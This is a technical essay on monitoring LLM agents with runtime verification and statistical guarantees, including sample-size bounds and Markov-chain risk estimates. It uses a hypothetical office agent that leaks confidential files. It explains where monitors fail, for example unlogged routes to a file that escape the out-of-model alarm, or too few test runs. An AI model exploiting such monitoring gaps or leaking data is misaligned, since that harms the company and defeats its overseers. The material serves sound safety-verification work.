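# Statistical models of agent behaviour for runtime verification: PAC and conformal guarantees and their limits

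## What a runtime monitor has to assume about an agent

Runtime verification checks a system against a formally stated rule while the system runs. A *run* is one execution of the system on one task, and a *trace* is the recorded sequence of the run's states or events. A *runtime monitor* is a program that reads the trace as it grows and issues a *verdict* on the rule after each new entry. Runtime verification can work without a complete model of the system, which model checking needs in order to explore, before the system runs, everything it could do. Bollig (2026), in the university lecture notes *Runtime Verification*, describes runtime verification as particularly useful for systems whose behaviour can be observed but whose inner workings cannot.

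An agent built on a large language model receives an instruction, chooses an action such as opening a file or sending a message, receives the result and chooses again. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, judges it impractical for now to verify a whole pipeline containing a language model in advance, and gives runtime verification a complementary role. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports that the defences shipped with such agents are mostly rule-based, and replays recorded traces to test whether monitors can enforce policies that span several steps. Monitoring a live run is harder than monitoring a replay, because the policy applies to the whole run and the monitor has access only to the steps taken so far.

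### The three verdicts

The standard solution to this difficulty is to define the verdict by what could still happen. The monitor reports *satisfied* if every possible continuation of the trace gives a run that keeps the rule, *violated* if every possible continuation gives a run that breaks it, and *inconclusive* otherwise. The first two verdicts are permanent because each new entry in the trace only removes continuations, and whatever held for all of them still holds for those that remain.

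A monitor's verdict depends on which sequences of events count as possible. Classical runtime verification, as Bollig describes it, treats the system as a complete black box that can produce any sequence of events.

Suppose an office agent answers mail and prepares documents for a company under the rule "never send a message outside the company while a confidential file is open". A monitor needs only four states to check this rule. In W, the agent is working with no confidential file open. In C, a confidential file is open. The agent enters V if it sends a message outside the company while a confidential file is open, and F if it finishes without doing so. V and F are final. An *abstraction* maps the agent's full situation, including its documents and half-written messages, to one of these four states.

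If the trace so far is W, W, C, W, the verdict is "inconclusive", because the agent might finish next or might open another file and send its contents to a competitor. Once V appears, every continuation contains the violation, so the verdict is permanently "violated". The monitor cannot return "satisfied" while the agent is still working, because even after a thousand harmless steps some continuation passes through C to V. Such rules are *safety properties*, meaning that every violation shows up in some finite trace, though compliance may never do so.

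Even after seeing F, the monitor can rule out a later V only by assuming that nothing more happens once the agent has finished. If any sequence of the four letters were possible, V could follow F. This is a first, very modest example of a *behavioural assumption*, which is anything a monitor takes for granted about how the agent and its environment can continue.

Some rules are harder to monitor than the office rule. Henzinger and Saraç (2020), in *Monitorability Under Assumptions*, consider the rule that an acknowledgement follows every request. Any finite trace can continue with acknowledgements forever, which keeps the rule, or with requests forever, which breaks it. A monitor for this rule is useless because its verdict is always inconclusive. A rule is *monitorable* if every finite trace has at least one finite extension that settles it. The office rule meets this weak condition, since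 a detour through C to V would settle any unfinished trace, but if the agent behaves well, the monitor stays inconclusive until the last step.

### Verdicts under an assumption

A monitor can sometimes reach a verdict earlier if it assumes that certain continuations cannot occur. Suppose the company's file server releases a confidential file at most once per run and refuses every later request. In the trace W, C, W, the agent has opened its one file and closed it again. V can only follow C, because the violation consists of sending while the file is open, and C cannot occur again. No remaining continuation violates the rule, so the monitor can report "satisfied" while the agent is still running. Without the assumption, the same trace is inconclusive.

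Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019), in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, give this idea an exact form. Call the assumption K, the observed trace u, and let L(K, u) be the set of runs that K allows and that agree with u. Then the verdict is

- *out-of-model* if L(K, u) is empty,
- *satisfied* if L(K, u) is not empty and every run in it keeps the rule,
- *violated* if L(K, u) is not empty and every run in it breaks the rule,
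- *inconclusive* in all other cases.

The fourth verdict has a logical reason as well as a practical one. When the system breaks the assumption, the set of runs consistent with that assumption is empty. It is then trivially true both that all runs in the set keep the rule and that all of them break it, so a monitor without the fourth verdict would have grounds for both verdicts at once. An earlier scheme by Martin Leucker left the output undefined in this case.

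This happens with the office agent if the trace W, C, W continues with another C. The server has then released a second file, so the assumption is false and the monitor switches from "satisfied" to "out-of-model". The earlier verdict followed correctly from the assumption, but because the assumption was false, it gave no assurance about the agent, which now has a confidential file open and may be one step from V.

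The "out-of-model" alarm also misses some false assumptions. If the agent can reach a confidential file by a route that nobody logs, the trace shows W throughout and still fits the model. When the alarm does go off, it shows only that the run broke the assumption, and the agent may still have followed the rule. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (Cimatti, Grosen et al., 2024), which extends the method to rules with deadlines, gives an example in which an event arrives too late to break the rule but still breaks the assumption. The right response in that case is to repair the assumption.

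A true assumption about a system can let a monitor reach verdicts earlier, or reach verdicts that were otherwise impossible. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta built monitors for 55 common rule patterns, with and without the assumption that the system enters a certain kind of state at most twice. The assumption made eight previously unmonitorable patterns monitorable. On 500 random traces of 50 states each, fifteen monitors with the assumption sometimes reached a verdict earlier than their counterparts without it, though only five did so on more than 50 traces. They also modelled a bottling line in which a fault leaves a bottle unfilled. In one trace the fault occurs at state 4. The monitor with the model reports the violation at state 6, while the one without it cannot do so until state 10, when the bottle reaches the end of the line.

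These results show what a monitor can gain from an assumption, but they do not measure the harm that a false assumption does. The random traces were generated from the assumption itself, so "out-of-model" could not occur, and a model checker selected the bottling trace because the assumption helps there.

A stronger assumption can help a monitor, but it can also make a rule impossible to monitor. For the request rule, Henzinger and Saraç assume that if a second request arrives while the first is still unanswered, no acknowledgement will ever come. Two requests in a row are then enough to decide the rule. They also give the rule "*a* never occurs, and from some point on only *c* occurs". With no assumption, a single *a* decides it. If *a* is assumed never to occur, a monitor can no longer decide it. The office rule does not have this problem, because a safety property remains one under every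 stronger assumption, and every safety property is monitorable.

Loosening an assumption can also stop a monitor from deciding whether a rule holds. A monitor may be able to decide this under each of two assumptions, but not if we assume only that one or the other holds, because the same event proves the rule under the first and refutes it under the second. A company could have this problem if it runs two versions of an agent and cannot tell from a trace which version produced it.

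### Why the assumption has to come from recorded runs

An engineer can read the file server's limit in its configuration, and the model of the bottling line describes machinery whose workings somebody understood. Nobody has written down a comparable description of how the agent chooses its actions. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025), which presents a monitoring framework for language-model agents, describes the agent's actions as following an "implicit stochastic policy", a set of probabilities for the next action that depends on the history of the interaction. A company may have every weight of the neural network and still have no list of the continuations that those weights rule out.

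Ferrando (2025) argues in *Watchdogs and Oracles* that a monitor cannot observe a language model's reasoning state, only its outputs and a few internal signals, such as probabilities. The prompt does not determine an agent's behaviour either. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, shows two runs of an agent that answers questions about code, in which the prompts and final answers are identical but the traces differ.

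That leaves recorded runs as the source, but they cannot show that a behaviour is impossible. If no recorded run of the office agent passes from C to V, the agent may be incapable of it, or the sample may have been too small or the tasks too easy. Wang and colleagues warn that sparse data wrongly make some states look unreachable, and they add a small constant to the count of every transition that makes sense in the domain, observed or not. The server's limit was a flat prohibition, but an assumption drawn from runs should instead give probabilities, which makes the monitor's verdict probabilistic too.

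### Three forms of probabilistic assumption

The simplest probabilistic assumption is that a run of the office agent, on a given mix of tasks, has a fixed probability of ending in V. *Statistical model checking* estimates this probability by sampling runs and counting how many end in V. The method requires no theory of what happens inside a run, so its estimate is of little use during one. The estimate is the same at the first step as when the agent has a confidential file open and a message half written.

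Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* that a system certified as safe with probability 0.99 can still produce an unsafe run, which a runtime monitor is meant to detect. They give the example of a simulated system that satisfies its rule in half of all runs. Before a run starts, the best available estimate that it will satisfy the rule is 0.5, but after the first hundred steps, forecasts of the rest of the run permit a much more confident answer.

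A monitor can also assume a full model of the agent's behaviour, with a risk for each state. This is usually a *discrete-time Markov chain* (DTMC), a finite set of states with fixed probabilities for the next step that depend only on the current state. The monitor computes with this chain, called a *surrogate model*, in place of the agent. It can use the transition probabilities among W, C, V and F to calculate the chance of ever reaching V, separately from W and from C, so the verdict changes as the agent moves. In the framework of Wang and colleagues, the monitor intervenes when the probability of staying safe drops below a user-set threshold.

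This model is very useful, but it makes strong assumptions. The paper describes the agent's policy as depending on the history, whereas the chain uses only the current state. It therefore puts an agent that opened the file to update a figure and one that opened it because a stranger asked for a copy in the same state, C, and assigns them the same risk.

The third form of assumption concerns how wrong a predictor's forecasts of the rest of the run tend to be, rather than how the agent chooses. The predictor can be any neural network. Its forecast is often a *robustness value*, which is positive when a trace satisfies the rule and negative when it violates it, with a magnitude that measures by how much. *Conformal prediction* uses the predictor's errors on a *calibration set*, runs kept out of its training, to set a margin that a new error exceeds with probability at most α, the *miscoverage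 level*. If the forecast minus the margin is above zero, the monitor can report "satisfied" at that level.

Lindemann, Qin and colleagues describe the method as free of assumptions about the underlying distribution of runs, meaning that the distribution may have any shape. The calibration runs must still be independent draws from it, and the guarantee covers one further draw from the same distribution. It therefore does not cover an agent working in a different office, because that agent's runs come from a different distribution.

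### Independence, exchangeability and the two guarantees

Two runs are *independent* if the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for the other. Runs of the office agent are nearly independent if a tester restores the mailbox, the files and the agent's memory before each one. If the agent keeps notes from run to run, it can repeat a mistake from the first run in the next fifty, and those fifty runs then provide far less information than fifty independent runs would.

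*Exchangeability* is a weaker assumption than independent draws from one distribution. It requires only that reordering the calibration runs and the new run would not change their joint probability. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, a survey by Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), notes that independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable draws need not be independent. For example, if a tester draws tasks at random from a fixed list without replacement, the draws are dependent because no task can come up twice, yet every order of the same tasks is equally likely. Exchangeability generally fails when a monitor is calibrated on last year's version of the agent and used on this year's, because the order of the runs then carries information.

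Under a *PAC guarantee* ("probably approximately correct"), an estimate is within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ over the sampled data. For example, suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.30, and let ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01. If many people each toss the coin enough times and report the share of heads, then in the long run at most one in a hundred of them will report a share outside the range from 0.25 to 0.35. Here δ bounds the probability of drawing a misleading sample, not the probability of any outcome on the next toss, which lands heads with probability 0.30 regardless of earlier tosses.

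Conformal prediction guarantees *marginal coverage*, P(new error ≤ margin) ≥ 1 − α, where the probability is taken over the calibration set and the new run together. Because this is an average, it can hide poor coverage on some kinds of task. Suppose α is 0.1, and 80 per cent of an agent's tasks are short and 20 per cent are long. A margin that holds on every short task but only half of the long ones has a coverage of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, which still meets the guarantee. The average also runs over calibration sets, so a company that has drawn an unlucky set may get less than 90 per cent coverage for as long as it uses that set. The PAC guarantee accounts for the chance of an unlucky set separately, in δ, whereas marginal coverage includes it in α.

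Papers use these letters for different quantities, so it is safest to reserve ε and δ for the PAC guarantee and α for miscoverage, even when a paper's own notation differs. Wang and colleagues use ε and δ in the PAC sense, but their α is the small constant they add to transition counts. In Lindemann, Qin and colleagues' paper, and in the later survey, δ is the miscoverage level. A reader who mistakes that δ for a PAC δ will think a value of 0.05 describes the quality of the sample, when it describes the next run.

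## Estimating how often an agent breaks a rule from sampled runs

Statistical model checking is the simplest way to estimate the probability of a violation from sampled runs. The tester divides the number of violations by the number of runs, n. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) lists efficiency, uniformity and simplicity as the method's main advantages. The method needs no access to the agent's weights, and the number of runs it requires does not grow with the size of the agent. The runs must be independent draws from the distribution that the company wants to know about, and much of the practical work goes into meeting this requirement.

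### Drawing the runs

Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024), in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?*, evaluate robots that have learned from human demonstrations. They advise testers to write down, before the first run, how they will draw the starting conditions and how many runs they will do. They say testers break the independence assumption if they keep running until enough good results have come in, or if they let the environment change between runs, for example as the light fades at sunset. For the office agent, a mailbox that fills up from run to run would also break the assumption.

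One run of the office agent normally covers one task. It begins from a restored starting state and ends in V (violation) or F (finished without a violation). If the deployed agent handles ten tasks in a session and remembers the earlier ones, the whole session should count as one run, and the estimate is then a rate per session.

Testers usually also set a time limit for each run. Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, require a time bound in the rules they check, since otherwise a simulated run might never end. With a limit of 100 steps, the tester estimates the probability of a violation within 100 steps, which can be lower than the probability of a violation at any time. Suppose that of 200 runs, four reach V and ten are still in W or C when the limit stops them. The share that would eventually have reached V is between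 4/200 and 14/200, or 2 and 7 per cent. Discarding the ten unfinished runs would hide this uncertainty, and long runs may well be riskier.

The tester must also decide how often each kind of task comes up. Suppose the office agent breaks the rule in 1 per cent of runs on ordinary mail, and in 20 per cent of runs in which a stranger asks for a confidential file. If these requests make up 5 per cent of runs, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.95 per cent. If they make up half of all runs, it is 10.5 per cent. Unless the tester assigns a probability to these requests, the agent has no single violation rate, only a range from 1 to 20 per cent. Younes and Simmons formally require a probability measure on the set of runs, because the probability that a rule holds is undefined without one.

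Software can fill this gap without the user noticing. In *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) ran experiments on models that left some choices open. They followed a convention of the modelling language and picked among the options uniformly at random. This is harmless when comparing statistical methods. For a deployed agent, it means assuming that users are equally likely to take each option, which is a strong claim, and no fixed probability describes an attacker who adapts to what works.

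A company that has only old logs cannot carry out such a plan. *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* presents a method for this case, but recommends the approach of Younes and Simmons whenever a tester can generate runs on demand, because a tester who cannot do so does not fully control the probability of a wrong answer.

### How many runs an estimate needs

Let p be the true violation rate and p̂ the observed share of violations. Okamoto proved in 1959 that n independent runs overestimate p by ε or more with probability at most e^(−2nε²). The same limit holds for underestimates, so the probability of an error of at least ε in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for n gives the *Okamoto bound*, which many papers call the Hoeffding or Chernoff-Hoeffding bound:

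n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is 3.689/0.02 = 184.4, so 185 runs are enough. For ε = 0.01, it is a hundred times as large, and the tester needs 18,445 runs. Increasing confidence takes far fewer extra runs than increasing precision. Lowering δ from 0.05 to 0.01 at ε = 0.1 raises the number only from 185 to 265.

With a margin of ten points, 185 runs give little information about a small risk. If the estimate is 2 per cent, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12 per cent. The agent might send out a confidential file once in a thousand runs or once in nine. To estimate a 2 per cent risk to within half a point, the Okamoto bound requires 73,778 runs.

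The bound is so demanding partly because it holds for every p, including rates near one half, where the observed share varies most. An *exact binomial interval*, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, uses the number of violations that actually occurred. Suppose the office agent reaches V in 4 of 200 runs, an observed rate of 2 per cent. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval is the rate at which four or fewer violations would have a probability of only 2.5 per cent. The lower end is the rate at which four or more would have that probability. With v violations, and with B(q; a, b) for the q-quantile of the beta distribution, the interval is

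from B(δ/2; v, n − v + 1) to B(1 − δ/2; v + 1, n − v).

This gives about 0.5 to 5.0 per cent. For the same 200 runs, the Okamoto bound gives a margin of 9.6 percentage points, so the interval is 0 to 11.6 per cent. Even the narrower interval spans a factor of ten, so a company that starts 1,000 runs a month could average anywhere from 5 to 50 monthly violations.

If no violation occurs, the calculation can be done by hand. An agent with a violation rate of 1 per cent completes n runs without a violation with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 0.05 at n = 299. So 299 runs without a violation put the rate below 1 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. However, even an agent with a true rate of 0.5 per cent would probably fail this test, because it has a 78 per cent chance of at least one violation in 299 runs.

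Extending a test after seeing a violation can raise the chance of wrongly passing an agent above the permitted level. A plan for 473 runs that tolerates one violation also supports the claim "below 1 per cent" at 95 per cent confidence, provided the tester chose it in advance. Suppose instead that the tester passes the agent after 299 runs if there are no violations, but continues to 473 if there is one and passes the agent if no second violation occurs. An agent with a violation rate of exactly 1 per cent passes at the first stage with probability 0.050 and at the second with probability 0.026. The total is 0.076, about one and a half times the permitted 0.05, although either plan would be valid on its own.

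### Tests that stop early

Often the company only needs to decide whether the rate is acceptable, not estimate it. Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test* is a sound way to check the results after every run and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough to decide. Younes and Simmons introduced it to the verification of probabilistic systems.

The test cannot separate a rate just below the threshold from one just above it, so the tester picks two rates with a gap between them, called the *indifference region*. Suppose the office agent is good enough at 1 per cent and unacceptable at 3 per cent, and the company does not mind which answer it gets for rates in between. The tester also limits the probability of each kind of error, to a for rejecting an agent whose rate is 1 per cent or lower and to b for accepting one whose rate is 3 per cent or higher. (Younes and Simmons call these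 limits α and β, and write δ for half the width of the indifference region.) With a = b = 0.05, the test runs as follows.

1. Start with a ratio R = 1. R compares how probable the results so far would be at a rate of 3 per cent with how probable they would be at 1 per cent.
2. After a run with a violation, multiply R by 0.03/0.01 = 3. After a clean run, multiply it by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98.
3. If R is at least (1 − b)/a = 19, stop and reject the agent. If R is at most b/(1 − a) = 1/19, stop and accept it. Otherwise do another run.

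An agent that never breaks the rule passes after 145 runs, and each violation delays acceptance by about 55 runs. The test rejects an agent with three violations in the first 20 runs. If R has not already crossed a threshold, it is about 1.5 after 200 runs with 4 violations, so the test continues. That seems right, because the observed rate of 2% is in the middle of the indifference region.

A fixed-size test with the same two error rates needs about 520 runs. By Wald's approximation, the sequential test takes about 290 on average if the true rate is 1 per cent, about 200 if it is 3 per cent and about 390 at the worst rate in between. *SReach* (2014), which describes a checker for systems that mix continuous motion with random events, calls the test optimal because it minimises the average number of samples. A single test can need many more runs than the average. It ends with probability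 1, as *Distributed Parametric and Statistical Model Checking* (2011) notes, but the number of runs has no fixed maximum. Younes and Simmons point to a truncated version by Wald for testers who need a limit.

The stopping rule printed in Younes and Simmons's paper attaches the two decisions to the wrong thresholds, so anyone who programs the test should check it. *SReach* gives the rule correctly. Younes and Simmons's paper also states its guarantee in two forms, one of which reverses the condition. *Acceptance Sampling and its Use in Probabilistic Verification*, by Younes, correctly states that the test limits the probability of accepting an agent given that the agent is bad. The probability that an accepted agent is bad can be far higher. Suppose both error rates are 5 per cent and a company submits 100 versions, of which 90 are bad, with a rule-breaking rate of 3 per cent, and 10 are good,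 with a rate of 1 per cent. The test may accept four or five of the bad versions and nine or ten of the good ones, so about a third of the accepted versions would be bad.

### Intervals that miss their stated confidence

Budde and colleagues call a procedure *sound* if its intervals contain the true value with at least the stated probability, whatever that value is. Many common procedures, including the textbook interval p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), are correct only on average over all possible rates, or only in the limit of very large samples. If no violation occurs, p̂ is 0 and the textbook interval shrinks to the single point 0, which would mean that the agent never breaks the rule. An agent with a violation rate of 1 per cent produces 100 clean runs 37 per cent of the time, so with 100 runs the 95 per cent interval misses the true rate more than a third of the time.

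The paper lists the default methods of the statistical model checkers its authors knew. When the user fixes the number of runs, five of eight tools use a sound method for probabilities, though three of those five use the wasteful Okamoto bound. When the user fixes the margin and the tool decides when to stop, only two of ten tools use a sound method. Most of the others recompute an interval after every run and stop once it is narrow enough. This is unsound even with the exact interval, because the interval's width depends on the results, which makes the tool more likely to stop after some results than others.

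In the paper's experiments, each analysis was repeated 5,000 times on 44 benchmark cases to count how often the 95 per cent confidence interval contained the reference value. The quantities estimated were average costs or rewards per run, not violation rates. With 1,000 runs per analysis, the textbook interval fell significantly short of 95 per cent in 10 cases, and in the worst case it contained the reference value 90.8 per cent of the time. The method that stops at a given width fell significantly short in 16 cases, with a worst case of 72.3 per cent. The average over all cases was still 93.7 per cent, so a user who checks a tool on a few easy models may not notice the problem.

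They recommend the exact interval for probabilities. For a margin of one percentage point at 95 per cent confidence, it needs at most 9,701 runs, while the Okamoto bound needs 18,445. They also describe a two-step plan. The tester uses part of δ to get a rough first interval, then calculates how many further runs are needed for the rate in that interval that requires the most. If the first step puts the office agent's rate below 6 per cent, roughly 2,500 further runs are enough.

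Agents built on language models are slow to run, so there is a strong temptation to make do with few runs. *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026) reports a statistical analysis of 20 runs of a simulated population in which a language model controls one member. The runs took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds for the same simulation without the language model. At about 446 seconds per run, 299 runs would take 37 hours on one machine and 18,445 would take 95 days.

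The tool in that study, MultiVeStA, stopped after 20 runs because the results varied so little that the interval was already within the 0.05 margin. By default it uses the stopping method that Budde and colleagues classify as unsound. The Okamoto bound would have required 738 runs. Twenty runs may well have been enough to estimate the share of contented members in a stable population, but they would be a poor basis for a claim about rare violations. If an agent breaks a rule in 2 per cent of its runs, about two in three samples of 20 runs will contain no violations, and the results within those samples will not vary at all.

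### Repeated tasks

All these numbers hold only if the runs are independent. Good tasks take a lot of work to write, so testers often write a few and repeat each many times. Suppose the 200 runs of the office agent consist of 20 tasks with 10 repeats each. Repeats of the same task tend to end the same way, because some tasks give the agent many chances to break the rule and others give it none. The *within-task correlation* ρ measures how similar the outcomes of these repeats are. It is 0 if two repeats of one task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 if all repeats of a task have the same outcome.

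With m repeats per task, the variance of the observed rate is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as for independent runs. For m = 10 and ρ = 0.3 the factor is 3.7, so the 200 runs have an *effective sample size* of 200/3.7, or about 54 independent runs. At a violation rate of 2 per cent, a correlation of 0.3 means that after one violation, the next repeat of the same task has a 31 per cent chance of another. All four violations may therefore come from a single task. As a rough guide, one violation in 54 independent runs gives an exact interval from about 0.05 to 9.9 per cent, roughly twice as wide as the interval for 4 in 200.

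Repeating the 20 tasks more often hardly helps, because the effective sample size stays below 20/0.3, or about 67, however many repeats the tester runs. Running 200 different tasks once each would give an effective sample size of 200, with the same number of runs as 20 tasks repeated 10 times each.

The problem disappears if the agent will only ever face these 20 tasks, each equally often, because the test then includes every task and the only uncertainty left is the agent's own randomness. Hoeffding's inequality, which includes Okamoto's as a special case, applies to independent runs even when their violation rates differ, so the margin for 200 runs still holds. For most companies, though, the tested tasks are a small sample of those the agent will face, and the calculation should treat them that way.

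### Rare violations

Plain counting is impractical when violations are very rare. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 runs without a violation. *Importance sampling* makes dangerous situations more frequent in the test, then weights each run to correct for this. Suppose strangers write to the office agent in 5 per cent of real runs and 50 per cent of test runs. A violation in a test run where a stranger writes then counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and a violation in any other test run counts as 0.95/0.5 = 1.9.

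The estimate is still right on average, but a single violation on ordinary mail now counts 19 times as much as one that a stranger provoked. The method hardly improves precision here, because about half of all violations come from ordinary mail, which the tester now samples less. It is useful when the tester knows where nearly all the violations come from. Sensitivity to a few heavy weights is a well-known weakness, and *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) mentions it as a reason to look for other methods. The exact binomial interval also no longer applies, because weighted runs are not yes-or-no results. Budde and colleagues leave sound estimates of rare events to future work.

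### Sampling at runtime

A monitor could also draw samples while the system is in use. *Statistical Runtime Verification for LLMs via Robustness Estimation* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2026), from the Runtime Verification 2025 conference, examines whether RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) could do this for language models. RoMA estimates how likely it is that a small random change to a particular input would change the model's answer.

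*Towards Robust LLMs*, an earlier version of the work, describes the procedure for a model that labels sentences as positive or negative. RoMA produces up to 1,000 variants of a sentence by replacing words with similar ones, and records the model's confidence in the runner-up label for each. It checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution and, if they do not, tries to transform them so that they do. It then uses the fitted curve to estimate the probability that the runner-up wins. This estimate can be small but above zero even when none of the 1,000 variants changed the answer, whereas counting the changed answers would give an estimate of zero.

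RoMA assumes that the scores are normally distributed, if necessary after a transformation. On 1,821 test sentences, the scores were normal in 82 per cent of cases for one version of the model and 75 per cent for another. For typing errors they were not normal even after the transformation. Levy and Perl (2026), who propose the method for certifying AI systems in *Bounding the Black Box*, accept that the formal guarantee is lost in such cases. RoMA's estimate for typing errors was still close, at 94.44 per cent robustness compared with 94.61 per cent from a complete count. On small networks where exact calculation is possible, the error was at most about one percentage point.

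An accuracy of one percentage point is of little use for very small risks. Levy and Perl use a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ as their example and suggest calculating the sample size from Hoeffding's inequality. At 99 per cent confidence and with a margin of 10⁻⁹, this requires more than 2 × 10¹⁸ samples. They also restrict the certificate to random faults, so for the office agent it would cover a stranger's typing errors but not a deliberate attack.

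RoMA is also slow for a monitor. On the small networks, one measurement took between seven and fifteen minutes. On sentiment classifiers with 110 million parameters, the full set of sentences took up to 36 minutes with word replacements and more than ten hours with typing errors. An agent's decision, unlike a classifier's answer, leads to further decisions. To sample those, a monitor would have to copy the agent's whole situation and let it play out many times before allowing the next step. At 446 seconds per continuation, a few hundred continuations would delay a single message by more than a day.

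### The run in progress

The office agent's 2 per cent, with its interval from 0.5 to 5.0 per cent, is the estimated probability, before a run begins, that the agent will break the rule at some point during the run. It can help a company decide whether to deploy the agent and how many incidents to expect, but it isn't updated as a run unfolds.

The same 200 traces can also be used to estimate the risk once the agent has opened a confidential file. Suppose it opened one in 40 of them. All four violations must be among these 40, since V can only follow C, so the estimated risk is 4/40, or 10 per cent, with an exact interval from 2.8 to 23.7 per cent. A monitor could act on this estimate, but it rests on a fifth of the runs, and every further distinction, such as whether the request came from a stranger, leaves fewer runs for each estimate. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of verification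 methods for such agents, describes an alternative, probabilistic model checking, which uses a Markov chain to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe state. A chain learned from the traces can pool transitions from different runs.

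## Learning a Markov chain or automaton from agent traces

Pooling data across runs works because different runs still share steps. A run in which the agent opened a confidential file, closed it and finished without incident is evidence about the risk of opening such a file. To learn a chain, the tester chooses a set of states, estimates the probability of each move between them, and calculates the risk from every state. In practice, the main difficulty is choosing the states, because the probabilities can be estimated by counting moves in the traces. *Are Agents Probabilistic Automata?* (Koohestani, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives automata models for standard agent designs from theory.

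### Choosing the states

*Predicate abstraction* defines the states by yes-or-no tests on the agent's full situation. The office agent needs three: whether a confidential file is open, whether the agent has sent a message outside the company with such a file open, and whether it has finished. Three tests give eight possible combinations, which the office example reduces to the states W, C, V and F. Ten tests give 1,024 combinations, and 200 runs would visit most of them rarely or never.

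The tests must at least cover what the rule mentions, and they can easily fail to when the states come from tool names. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reduces each message in a trace to a symbol, such as the name of the tool the agent called. Its twelve datasets need between 6 and 42 symbols each. If the symbols are only tool names, a message to a colleague and a message to a competitor get the same symbol, so no chain built on those symbols can represent the office rule.

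The tests should also cover anything else that changes what the agent is likely to do next, and nobody has a list of those factors in advance. *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) presents a framework that learns a model while the agent works, using states that the developer writes by hand in a configuration file. For an agent that repairs software, these states are stages such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug".

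### Counting transitions

In a new example batch of 200 complete runs, the office agent's tasks involve confidential files more often than before. The agent again breaks the rule in four runs. This table counts every step in the batch.

| From | to W | to C | to F | to V | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 760 | 100 | 140 | 0 | 1,000 |
| C | 40 | 100 | 56 | 4 | 200 |

The *frequency estimate* of each probability is the count divided by the total for its row. For example, the agent moves from C to V with an estimated probability of 4/200, or 2 per cent. These are the *maximum-likelihood* estimates, the probabilities that make the recorded traces most likely.

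Let r(W) and r(C) be the probabilities of ever reaching V from W and from C. The risk in a state is the average of the risks one step later, with a risk of 1 in V and 0 in F:

r(W) = 0.76 r(W) + 0.10 r(C)

r(C) = 0.20 r(W) + 0.50 r(C) + 0.02

The first equation gives r(W) = (0.10/0.24) r(C). Substituting this into the second gives r(C) = 0.048 and r(W) = 0.020. The monitor would report a risk of 2.0 per cent while no confidential file is open and 4.8 per cent while one is. The same probabilities give a risk from C of 2.0 per cent over the next step and 3.0 per cent over the next two.

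The risk at the start of a run equals the raw frequency of 4 in 200. When every run starts in the same state and continues to the end, a chain fitted by counting always reproduces the observed share of runs in each final state. A company that only wants to know how often its agent breaks the rule therefore gains nothing from learning a chain.

### Smoothing

Frequency estimates give zero probability to any move absent from the sample. *Laplace smoothing* avoids this by adding a constant, usually 1, to the counts before dividing. If the tester adds 1 to the count of each of the seven moves that occurred in the office agent's traces, the probability of moving from C to V becomes 5/204, or about 2.5 per cent. Solving the two equations again gives a risk of about 2.4 per cent from W and 5.8 per cent from C.

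The result depends on which moves receive the constant. TraceToChain, the software presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), adds 1 to the count for every possible successor of every non-final state. For the office agent, this includes the move from W to V, which the definition of V rules out, and the risk from W rises to 2.9 per cent. ProbGuard avoids this error by adding the constant only to transitions that make sense in the domain.

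Smoothing matters most when the sample contains no violations. Suppose the four bad runs had finished safely, and the tester still smooths the move from C to V because that move is possible. The estimated risk from W is then about 0.5 per cent with a smoothing constant of 1 and about 0.05 per cent with a constant of 0.1. The traces are the same in both cases, so the tenfold difference comes from the tester's choice of constant.

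*TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) learns an agent's states from its logs. It leaves the counts unsmoothed and treats unobserved moves as absent. This suits its aim of detecting unusual runs, where a new move should stand out. In a risk calculation, the same choice would give every violation not yet seen a probability of zero.

### When the current state is not enough

The chain gives a risk of 4.8 per cent every time the agent has a confidential file open. The agent opened a confidential file in 80 of the 200 runs, and in 20 of those it closed the file and later opened a second one. However, all four violations in these traces happened while the second file was open.

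At that point the observed risk is 4 in 20, or 20 per cent, with an exact 95 per cent interval from about 6 to 44 per cent. The chain's estimate of 4.8 per cent is below this interval and predicts only about one violation in these 20 runs. If all 100 openings carried the same risk, the probability that all four violations would fall on the 20 that were second openings would be roughly 1 in 800.

The agent might be copying material from the first file into a draft and sending the draft while the second file is open. Whatever the cause, the chain cannot represent the effect, because the *Markov assumption* makes the future depend only on the current state, and C is the same state both times.

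The tester can repair this by splitting the states according to history. Suppose the agent closed the first file and went on working in 32 runs, and did the same after the second file in 8. The split chain then gives these risks:

| Situation | Runs reaching it | Violations | Risk, split chain | Exact 95% interval | Risk, original chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No confidential file opened yet | 200 | 4 | 2.0% | 0.5–5.0% | 2.0% |
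| First file open | 80 | 4 | 5.0% | 1.4–12.3% | 4.8% |
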